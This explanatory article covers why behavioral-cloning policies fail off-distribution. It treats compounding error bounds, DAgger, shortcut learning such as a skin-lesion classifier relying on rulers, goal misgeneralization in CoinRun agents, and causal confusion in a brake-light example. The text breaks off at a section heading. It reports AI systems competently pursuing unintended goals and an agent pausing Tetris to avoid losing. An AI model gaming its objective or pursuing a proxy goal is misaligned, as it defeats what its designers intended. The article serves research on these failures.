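# When behavioral cloning fails off-distribution: wrong goals or supervised shortcuts

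## How behavioral cloning works and why its mistakes accumulate

Behavioral cloning (BC) trains a machine to carry out a task by copying an expert. Engineers record what the expert observed and did, fit a model that predicts the expert's actions from those observations, and then let the model act in the expert's place for many steps in a row. The model is trained as a classifier but used as an agent, which raises the question of whether to describe its failures in new conditions as a classifier's reliance on an unreliable cue or as an agent's competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

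### Learning from demonstrations

The expert can be a person or another program. A demonstration is a recording of one run by the expert, a sequence of observations each paired with the action the expert chose. Engineers use these recordings to fit a policy, which is a function from observations (or histories of observations) to actions. In many current systems, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action.

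Training raises the probability of the expert's actions. If the expert took action a on observation x, and π(a | x) is the probability that the policy π gives to that action, then training minimizes the following sum over all recorded steps:

Σ log(1 / π(a | x))

Minimizing this logarithmic loss is the same as maximizing the log-probability of the expert's actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language modeling is based on the same loss, with the text so far as the observation and the next piece of text as the action.

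Suppose a human driver brakes for a pedestrian. A policy that gives braking a probability of 0.9 on that camera image has a loss of about 0.1 for the step, and a policy that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the loss is often the squared distance between the predicted and recorded angles. The loss doesn't include a reward or the consequences of an action, such as whether the car arrives safely. If a policy gives braking a probability of 0.01, the loss is the same whether the driver braked for a pedestrian or only slowed for a bend.

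*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces behavioral cloning to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. A well-known early driving system was ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a first version that learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images. Each image was labeled with the turn that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead, so the "expert" was a geometric calculation. The van followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau's follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, replaced the calculation with a human driver. After about five minutes of training on the person's steering, the network could steer the van itself at up to 20 miles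 per hour. Robot policies have since become far more general. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language-action models, which connect images and written instructions to robot movements, and demonstrations remain one of the main sources of training experience.

### Why a good test score can mislead

Engineers can test a cloned policy in two ways. In open-loop testing, they score its predictions on recorded data held out from training. In closed-loop testing, they let the policy act, and each action affects the situation it faces next. The distinction hardly matters for an image classifier, since a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next photograph. But a robot's actions shape the sensor data on which it acts next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) centers on this feedback loop.

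When a policy is tested on recorded data, the images come from the expert's driving, but in use they come from the policy's own driving. If the car drifts half a meter to the left, its camera may produce an image unlike any in the expert's data, because the expert kept to the middle of the lane. This difference between the situations in training and in use is called distribution shift, and the new situations are off-distribution. The policy may predict poorly in them and the car may drift further, which makes the next image even less like the training data. This growth of error over time is called compounding error.

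Pomerleau had already identified the problem when he began training on human steering. A person who drives well never shows the network how to get back to the center of the road. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software, producing 14 extra views in which the van appeared up to 1.25 meters out of place or up to 6 degrees out of line, and recomputed the steering for each one so that it led back to the driver's path. The earlier, simulated training set already contained displaced views, so the first ALVINN had plausibly learned to correct small errors. This would explain why it could drive even though, in open-loop tests on new simulated images, its choice among 45 steering directions was within two steps of the correct one only about 90% of the time.

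De Haan and colleagues trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations of the video game Pong, but displayed the previous action on the screen for one of them. The policy that could see the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. The researchers attribute this to causal confusion, in which a policy relies on inputs that accompany the expert's actions without causing them.

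### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, quantify the damage that compounding mistakes can do. They consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. They define ε as the average probability per step that the policy picks a different action from the expert's in the states the expert visits.

While the policy has matched the expert at every step so far, it is in a state that the expert would also have reached, and so the error rate from the expert's data still applies. The chance of at least one mismatch somewhere in the run is then no more than the sum of the chances at the single steps, which is Tε. After the first mismatch the training data guarantee nothing. In the worst case the policy pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Multiplying the chance of a mismatch by the largest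 possible loss gives T²ε. If J(π) is the expected total cost of the policy and J(π*) that of the expert, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, an ordinary classifier that labels 100 unrelated images makes 0.1 mistakes on average. A cloned policy with the same error rate can incur an extra cost of 10, a hundred times as much. If the task is ten times as long, the classifier makes 1 mistake on average, while the bound on the policy's extra cost rises to 1,000, the cost of failing at every step.

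This kind of bound describes the worst case, and losses are lower on many tasks, but the worst case can occur. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of error at the first step and none later. If the policy can't recover from that error, the expected loss is 10, which matches the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which expected mistakes grow quadratically with the number of steps while ε is small. For the same error rate and number of steps, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

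### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

In the same paper, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the data that ordinary demonstrations lack. It first trains a policy with plain BC. The policy then performs the task, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have chosen. DAgger adds these pairs to the existing data and retrains the policy on all of it. After several rounds, the training set contains the states the policy tends to reach and the expert's actions for recovering from them.

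The gain depends on how easily the expert can recover from mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on the states it visits itself, rather than on the expert's, has an extra cost of at most uTε. If u is 3, the bound for the example above is 0.3 instead of 10. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. ε may also be larger on the learner's states than it was on the expert's, since the learner's states may be harder or more varied.

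In a test on the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert steered around a track floating in space, where a bad turn meant a fall. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Plain BC did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and none contained a recovery. The DAgger policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Plain BC stagnated here too, and its Mario often stood pressed against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when Mario was already touching the obstacle.

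These results are good evidence that more data of the same kind may not help. DAgger has a practical drawback, however, because the expert must be available during training. De Haan and colleagues note that it isn't always possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would reach.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard reason to consider BC inferior to interactive methods. Foster and colleagues showed that the gap is smaller than the bound suggests. Where the older argument adds up the probability of a mismatch at each step, Foster and colleagues used the probability that the policy and a deterministic expert disagree anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whether the expert or the policy is acting, because their runs coincide up to the first disagreement. One can therefore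 measure it on the expert's data and apply it to the policy's behavior without an extra factor of T.

Training with the log loss controls exactly this whole-run quantity. With n demonstrations, a set of |Π| candidate policies, and a total reward that lies between 0 and R, the policy's expected shortfall against the expert is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

The number of steps, T, does not appear in the formula. If R stays fixed, longer tasks need no more demonstrations than shorter ones. If each step can earn up to one point, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, rather than to T² as in the older analysis.

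This result requires the set of candidate policies to contain the expert's own policy. The policies should also share parameters across time steps, as neural networks normally do, because a separate policy for each step would make log|Π| grow with T. If the expert acts partly at random and every step earns reward, the dependence on T can again be quadratic in the worst case. If the best available policy still differs from the expert by some average amount per step, the classical version of BC again multiplies that error by T, although Foster and colleagues recover a bound without T under a stricter measure of the mismatch.

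The experimental results match the theory. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the runs became longer. It did get worse in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the expert's rule also became more complex with length.

They also prove that, under these same conditions, no interactive method can do better in every case. This is consistent with the kart result, which the theorem does not cover, because the kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel picture and almost certainly could not reproduce a human's steering.

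### When actions are continuous

In both the quadratic bound and the newer one, a step counts as correct only if the policy's action is identical to the expert's. This works for pressing buttons or choosing words, but a steering angle or a joint torque is a real number, and a learned policy will practically never match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple class of functions that a learner can fit to within 1/n from n examples, while its predictions still differ from the true values 100% of the time. The error rate ε is then 1, and the quadratic bound guarantees nothing.

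They then prove that small numerical errors can grow exponentially, even in a control problem that looks harmless. In their main theorem, the expert and the environment are smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out quickly, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Yet for any smooth, deterministic policy that a learner derives from the demonstrations, there is a version of the problem in which the policy's error in use is at least of the order of 1.05^T times the prediction error achievable on the expert's data, until the error in use reaches a ceiling. At T = 100, the factor is about 130. If the environment is unstable without control, the factor can be 2^T, and no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid this, whatever kind of policy it produces.

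The construction has two possible environments that differ in only one direction. The expert never strays in that direction, so its demonstrations don't show which environment the learner is in. A correction that steadies the system in one environment destabilizes it in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a smooth policy that copies the expert on the recorded states cannot do that. In simulations, closed-loop performance worsened during training while the open-loop validation loss fell, and random actions outperformed every learned policy.

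Simchowitz and colleagues also identify three ways to limit the accumulation of errors. Action chunking, in which the policy executes several actions before using new sensor readings, removed the exponential growth in their simulations. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by a random process that depends on the situation, reduced the damage. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states make even plain BC safe, with a bound that grows only in proportion to T. This is consistent with Pomerleau's success with shifted images, although he developed his method through practice, without a theorem to support it.

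The exponential result describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow exponentially. So how fast errors compound on a given robot depends on how its body and surroundings respond to small errors and on how varied the demonstrations were, and an open-loop score measures neither.

### How a mistake grows and where it leads

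All of this theory takes the size of the policy's error as given and predicts how much that error will reduce performance. It also assumes that the policy runs in the same environment that produced the demonstrations, so only the policy's own actions can cause distribution shift. Many failures of cloned policies begin with a change in the environment, before the policy's own actions have caused any shift.

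ALVINN once failed in this way after Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in the direction it had been trained in, but in the other direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other. When Pomerleau examined the network's internal units, he found that they detected the road only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The van started swerving because the network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, whereas compounding error can only describe how a swerve widens once it has begun.

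The total cost also doesn't show what the policy is doing as the cost accumulates. The Mario that stands against an obstacle scores badly on distance because it has no useful response to the obstacle. A Mario that jumped every gap, dodged every enemy and ran back to the start of the stage would score just as badly, even though it had kept every skill the expert demonstrated.

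## Two reference cases: a classifier that detects rulers and a game agent that runs past the coin

The failure of a cloned policy can fall anywhere between two extremes, which two cases from outside behavioral cloning illustrate. A skin-cancer classifier that responds to the ruler in a photograph has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but depends on a cue that stops being reliable elsewhere. A video-game agent that runs skillfully to the wrong place shows goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but its behavior serves a goal other than the intended one.

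### Rulers in pictures of skin

A neural network can learn to sort photographs of moles into malignant and harmless ones. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) noted that their own algorithm was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) recount in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Rulers have no effect on tumors, but they correlate with malignancy because clinicians tend to add a small stick-on ruler to document a lesion's size when it looks suspicious, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO*.

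In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the ruler alone. They took magnified images of 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas and 107 harmless, and made six copies of each image, digitally adding a different kind of manufacturer's scale bar to each copy. A commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images classified all 910 versions, including the originals. Without a scale bar, it detected 87.0% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 87.9% of the harmless moles. No bar significantly changed the share of melanomas it detected. But with four of the six bars, it cleared at most 43.9% of the harmless moles, and in the worst case it labeled all 107 as melanomas.

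Winkler and colleagues also measured how well the network ranked the lesions. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was 0.953 without a bar. Only two of the bars reduced it significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to chance. At least two of the four harmful bars seem to have raised the scores of most lesions without much changing their order, although the study could have missed a modest loss in ranking because its sample had 23 melanomas. With those two bars, the network could still tell the lesions apart, but the threshold for "melanoma" was too low.

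This experiment changed the pictures but not the training data, so it leaves open whether the network had learned to associate rulers with melanoma or was simply disrupted by an unfamiliar object. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, varied the training data. They trained ten networks on a public dataset, inserting an artificial mark, a microscope lens, into a different percentage of the melanoma images for each network, from 0 to 90%. The more melanoma images carried the mark, the more the network relied on it. By the researchers' measure, the mark's share of the importance of all the listed features in the final output rose from about 0 to 43%.

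*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) finds the cue inside a trained network, where a single unit encodes measurement scale bars. The network uses this unit slightly more strongly for "melanoma". Attia and Mukherjee cite a more extreme result by Bissoto and colleagues, who erased the lesions from their training images. The resulting classifier still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists, so all its information must have come from outside the lesion.

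### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They sort all possible rules by the tests they pass. Most rules do not fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on fresh examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes on these fresh examples too, and fails only when the data differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works.

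"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or location. A person would go by shape. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training data favors one rule over another, and a test on more pictures of the same kind can't show which one the network learned. An open-loop test of a cloned policy has the same limitation, because its held-out recordings come from the same expert in the same conditions.

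A ruler can likewise raise a classifier's test score, as long as the test images come from clinics that measure worrying lesions. In another of Geirhos and colleagues' examples, a pneumonia classifier had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, recognizing the hospital gave reasonably good predictions until the scans came from new hospitals.

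The remedy is to break the correlation. Attia and Mukherjee left each lesion unchanged and replaced the surrounding skin with synthetic skin of varied tones. Training on the altered images reduced errors due to the background by a factor of almost four, with no loss of accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues stress that a network that has learned a shortcut still generalizes widely, but not in the direction its designers intended. For example, an image classifier can label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high confidence because the pattern shares some feature with real guitars. This failure could almost be described as a wrong goal, but they warn against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. They model this advice on Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against explaining behavior by higher mental processes when lower ones will do.

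They apply the same idea to systems that act. One of their examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. The loophole there was in the score, but an agent can also go wrong when the reward is correct.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game with computer-generated levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, so there was no expert to copy. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

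The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still competently reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. During training, running right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that the agent learned to collect the coin anywhere in a level, even when its position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth.

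The coin had little effect on the original agent's course, but the two groups differ slightly on how completely the agent ignored it. Langosco and colleagues compared it with an agent that couldn't see the coin and found that the original missed the coin somewhat less often. In Shah and colleagues' version, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them.

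The agent's goal might have been to reach the end wall rather than to run right, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Training also used a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. The critic and the actor, which chooses the moves, had therefore learned different stand-ins for the same reward.

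An agent can learn to pursue a stand-in for the reward even if the two match imperfectly in training. In another game, an agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where finding keys was the hard part. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

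Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it may only memorize sequences of actions. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. These conditions do not guarantee the failure, which also depends on which goal the learning method favors.

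### Agents and devices

A formal definition has to separate this kind of failure from plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues base theirs on a calculation by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. A trajectory, τ, is the record of what a system observed and did during one run. An observer can explain it by treating the system as a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to actions, or as an agent, which acts to maximize some reward function R. Each explanation makes the trajectory more or less probable:

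p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The sum for agents runs over all candidate reward functions. For each one, it takes the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the trajectory, and weights it by η_agt(R), the probability that the observer gave to R in advance. The sum for devices does the same for every candidate rule d. Langosco and colleagues call the two sums the agent mixture and the device mixture. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

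P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Langosco and colleagues say a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The policy acts as if it had a goal, but pursuing that goal earns little of the intended reward. The agent mixture also indicates which goal this might be, since the most likely R is the one with the largest term in the sum.

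Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle that moves around a grid with four colored balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in the cell in front of it. An agent's goal was one of the balloons, with an allowance for mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 900 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device mixture. The device mixture also gave a clearly higher probability when the triangle turned at every wall. The calculation could not have found a goal of avoiding walls, which a person might see in that behavior, because it was not among the four candidates.

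Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a larger grid. They compared a policy that reaches a fixed goal, the same policy after the goal has moved, a policy that moves at random from an unfamiliar starting point unless it happens to reach its old route, and a policy that finds the goal anywhere. In the table, a lower negative logarithm means the explanation fits the trajectories better.

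| Behavior | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start (capability misgeneralization) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

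For the policy that goes to the old place, the gap of 15.9 means that its behavior is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The random policy shows capability misgeneralization, where a system no longer acts competently in the new setting. Its low score does not mean that a device describes it well, because the device mixture explains these trajectories no better than random guessing. Picking one of four directions at random for 50 steps gives a negative log-probability of 50 · ln 4, or about 69.

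The calculation gives the expected answer in all four cases, but this is weak evidence about trained networks. The researchers constructed the trajectories by hand to match each type of behavior. Also, the devices' only input from the grid was the type of cell directly ahead. A device without any information about its position can't head for a fixed place across a grid. A richer class of devices might fit the path much better.

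Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, and they did not do it for CoinRun, so the case for calling the agent goal-directed rests on how well it copes with varied levels. But a device might also explain the agent's behavior quite well, because "run right and jump when something is in the way" is a fairly short rule.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's prior knowledge and candidate explanations. They consider a thermostat borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They consider the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo a strong candidate for a description by goals, even when it picks moves without any search. Its rule is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it tries to win at Go" is a very short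 description. A policy that reacts to each observation without planning can therefore still be easier to describe as an agent.

### A definition for any learned function

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what a model is capable of and which goals its behavior is consistent with, without using a reward function or comparing trajectories. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly relative to learning it from scratch. Tuning can mean using a better prompt or training further on a small amount of data. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one.

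The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent trained by reinforcement learning to visit colored spheres in the right order, often with an expert program it could follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully past all the obstacles, which is goal misgeneralization. It kept collecting penalties, even though its input included its recent rewards, and scored far worse than a random policy. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is capability misgeneralization.

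In another example, an agent trained in 25-step episodes in a world where it earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields protected it, and there were almost always monsters around. In 200-step runs, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behavior lay somewhere between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields. The agent reached this unfamiliar situation by doing well, whereas compounding error leads a policy into unfamiliar situations through its mistakes.

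Each definition covers cases the other excludes. Shah and colleagues require the policy to be capable of the intended task in the new environment, while Langosco and colleagues do not. Shah and colleagues would call a policy without that capability a capability failure, even if it purposefully went somewhere else. But their definition also covers systems that do not act over time, including a language model that asks needless questions and several image classifiers.

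Shah and colleagues list the ruler classifier with "detect tumors" as its intended goal and "detect rulers" as its misgeneralized goal. They list the pneumonia classifier's misgeneralized goal as detecting the hospital. A third classifier was supposed to recognize criminals by their faces but may have detected smiles, because people in the "non-criminal" photographs were smiling. A fourth was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow, because its makers had deliberately chosen only wolf pictures with snow in them. Shah and colleagues describe the capability retained by all four as "image feature detection".

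Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in supervised learning. They agree that reliance on unreliable features resembles goal misgeneralization, and that both involve competence in a sense. In reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to an understanding of how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. An agent can know how to jump over a gap and be wrong about where to go, while a classifier has no comparable division between capabilities and goals.

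Attributing a goal to the classifier adds nothing to our predictions, because "it aims to detect rulers" and "it answers 'malignant' when there is a ruler" lead to the same prediction for every picture. A goal is more useful for the CoinRun agent, because from "it aims to get to the right-hand end" we can predict that it will get around thousands of different obstacles in whatever way works, and a complete list of its reactions would be far longer. This supports Langosco and colleagues' caution about classifiers, though Shah and colleagues' definition is internally consistent, and researchers also dispute how useful the label is for any system.

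### Where a cloned policy belongs

A cloned policy is trained by supervised learning, like the classifier, but it acts in an environment, like the game agent. Its training includes no reward function to compare its goal against. When deployed, however, it produces trajectories, and researchers can apply the agents-and-devices calculation to these if they supply a measure of success at the intended task.

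Shah and colleagues' definition also needs adjusting for behavioral cloning. They take the intended goal from the score used in training, which in this case measures only how well the policy predicts the expert's actions. For a self-driving car, the intended goal has to be the task the designers want done, such as getting to the destination safely.

Training on an expert's choices can produce a wrong goal in the most literal sense, as Shah and colleagues show with a toy program that books flights. It scores each flight by the formula

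θ_cost · cost + θ_stops · stops + θ_night · night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. To set the three weights, it searches for values that reproduce the past choices of its user, Alice. Her own weights are −1, −5 and −3, since she likes cheap flights and dislikes night flights and, above all, stops.

Alice took a nonstop night flight at a cost of 7. She could have had a night flight with one stop for 4, or a day flight with one stop for 8. Her weights give these three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. Weights of 1 for cost, −5 for stops and 2 for flying at night give them 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight wins. Her second recorded choice also fits both sets of weights. If the program learns the second set, it prefers expensive night flights, and from a new list it books the worst flight by Alice's standards.

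The makers of this program built it to maximize a reward function that anyone can read. A neural network trained by behavioral cloning has only weights, which have no such plain meaning, so we have to infer from what it does in new conditions whether it behaves more like the flight program or the ruler classifier.

### Three questions for a failed policy

For a policy that did well in training and fails in a new setting, the two definitions suggest three questions:

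1. Does the policy keep the needed skills?
2. Is there a substantial task that it still does nearly optimally?
3. Does it return to that task when displaced?

The questions about skills and about a substantial task come from the criteria Shah and colleagues used to choose their examples. They required that a model clearly retain capabilities in the new setting and score near-optimally on some non-trivial task. The task must be substantial because almost any behavior is optimal for some trivial task, as a motionless robot's behavior is for the task of standing still.

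The question about displacement draws on the idea behind the agent mixture. A system that pursues a goal should act sensibly from any position, even one it would not have reached by itself, whereas a memorized route is useful only to a system already on it.

These are working tests, not an established standard, and none of them settles a case alone. A thermostat returns to its set temperature, but a simple rule explains this as well as a goal does. A cloned policy may also fail to return only because its demonstrations contained no recoveries, in which case the failure is little evidence of what its goal is.

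For the ruler classifier, the answer about skills is mixed. Winkler and colleagues' network still ranked lesions well with most of the scale bars, but with one it was close to chance. It wasn't simply detecting rulers either. In pictures without a scale bar, a pure ruler detector would call every lesion benign and miss every melanoma, whereas this network found 87% of them. The bar biased its judgment of the lesion but didn't replace it. A classifier like Bissoto and colleagues', which had no lesions to learn from, might come closer to a pure detector of some background cue, but that would hardly be a substantial task. The question about displacement doesn't apply, because a label has no effect on the next picture and the classifier has no course to be pushed off.

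The CoinRun agent clearly keeps its skills in the test levels. It dodges enemies, crosses obstacles and reliably reaches the end of levels full of hazards, which is a substantial task. Collecting a coin halfway along would take the same running and jumping. Strictly, Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that quick tuning could redirect the agent to the coin. The experiment with 2% randomized levels makes this plausible but does not prove it, because those agents trained with the random coins from the start.

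The evidence on displacement is less direct. The agent copes with newly generated levels, and it kept moving right when the wall no longer stopped it. These results suggest that it would probably resume its course if moved off its path mid-run, but neither test included this.

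## A car that brakes only when its brake light is on

A thought experiment by de Haan and colleagues is the standard example of a cloned policy that relies on the wrong cue. Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the light has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as its cause.

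### How a useless rule can be 96% accurate

Some invented numbers illustrate how well the wrong rule can score. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, in which the driver brakes for a pedestrian 200 times, for 10 frames each time. The light lags by one frame, so it shows whether the driver was braking a frame earlier. The frames then fall into four groups:

| Pedestrian | Brake light | Frames | Driver |
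|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | On | 1,800 | Brakes |
| Ahead | Off | 200 | Brakes |
| None | On | 200 | Does not brake |
| None | Off | 7,800 | Does not brake |

A policy that copies the light is wrong in the first frame of each braking episode, when the driver is already braking but the light is still off. It is wrong again in the first frame after the episode, when the driver has stopped braking but the light is still on. That makes 2 errors per episode and 400 in total, so the policy is 96% accurate.

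On the road, this policy never starts to brake. The brake light is off when the car sets out, so the policy doesn't brake, and the light stays off. In the recordings, the driver started each braking episode and the policy only had to continue it. The 200 frames where the policy failed to start braking were just 2% of the data, but all the later braking depended on the driver starting to brake in those frames.

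Another policy brakes in response to the pedestrian, but it starts braking two frames late and releases the brake one frame late. It makes 3 errors per episode, so it is only 94% accurate. An engineer who compared the two policies on recorded data would pick the one that never brakes.

### Seeing the light and switching it on

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Arrows run from the previous observation and the previous action to the current observation, because the pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is still there and the driver's braking turned on the light. An arrow runs from the pedestrian in the current observation to the driver's next action, but none runs from the light. The light and the next action are correlated only because both depend on what happened a moment earlier,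 a shared cause that De Haan and colleagues call a confounder. The light is a nuisance cue, and once the cloned policy is driving, the light depends on the policy's actions rather than the driver's.

Causal inference distinguishes two probabilities. p(A | X) is the probability that the expert takes action A when we observe X. p(A | do(X)) is the probability of A when somebody sets X from outside, which removes the arrows into X in the causal graph but keeps the arrows out of it. A question about the second probability is called an interventional query. For example, Schulte and Poupart (2024) note in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that people who visit a doctor are more likely than others to be ill, but making someone visit a doctor does not make them ill.

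For the brake light, the invented recording gives these values:

p(brake | light on) = 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.9

p(brake | light off) = 200 / 8,000 = 0.025

p(brake | do(light on)) = p(brake | do(light off)) = 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2

If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would ignore it and still brake in a fifth of all frames. BC learns from the observed correlation between the light and braking, but the car needs a policy that would still brake correctly if someone changed the light.

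De Haan and colleagues treat any shift in the observations as an intervention on X, so a policy that models p(A | do(X)) correctly is robust to all such shifts. They prove that a model can get p(A | do(X)) right for every observation only if it has identified the true causes of the expert's actions. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies.

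### Putting the last action on the screen

The researchers tested for causal confusion in five simulated tasks. These were MountainCar (getting a car up a hill), Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of each task, the imitator could also see the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the input for MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit on the screen for the games. In the control version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no digit.

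All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Policies without the cue approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. The clearest example is the earlier Pong result, in which the policy with the cue predicted better but played worse. The digit is artificial, but driving policies whose input shows their recent motion have a similar cue by default.

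The size of the effect depends on the task. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, ran a similar comparison using demonstrations from human experts in 15 Atari games. When they added the digit, the average score of plain BC fell from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert and from 734 to 263 in DemonAttack, but only from 22.4 to 22.1 in Freeway.

### Whether the error is about causes

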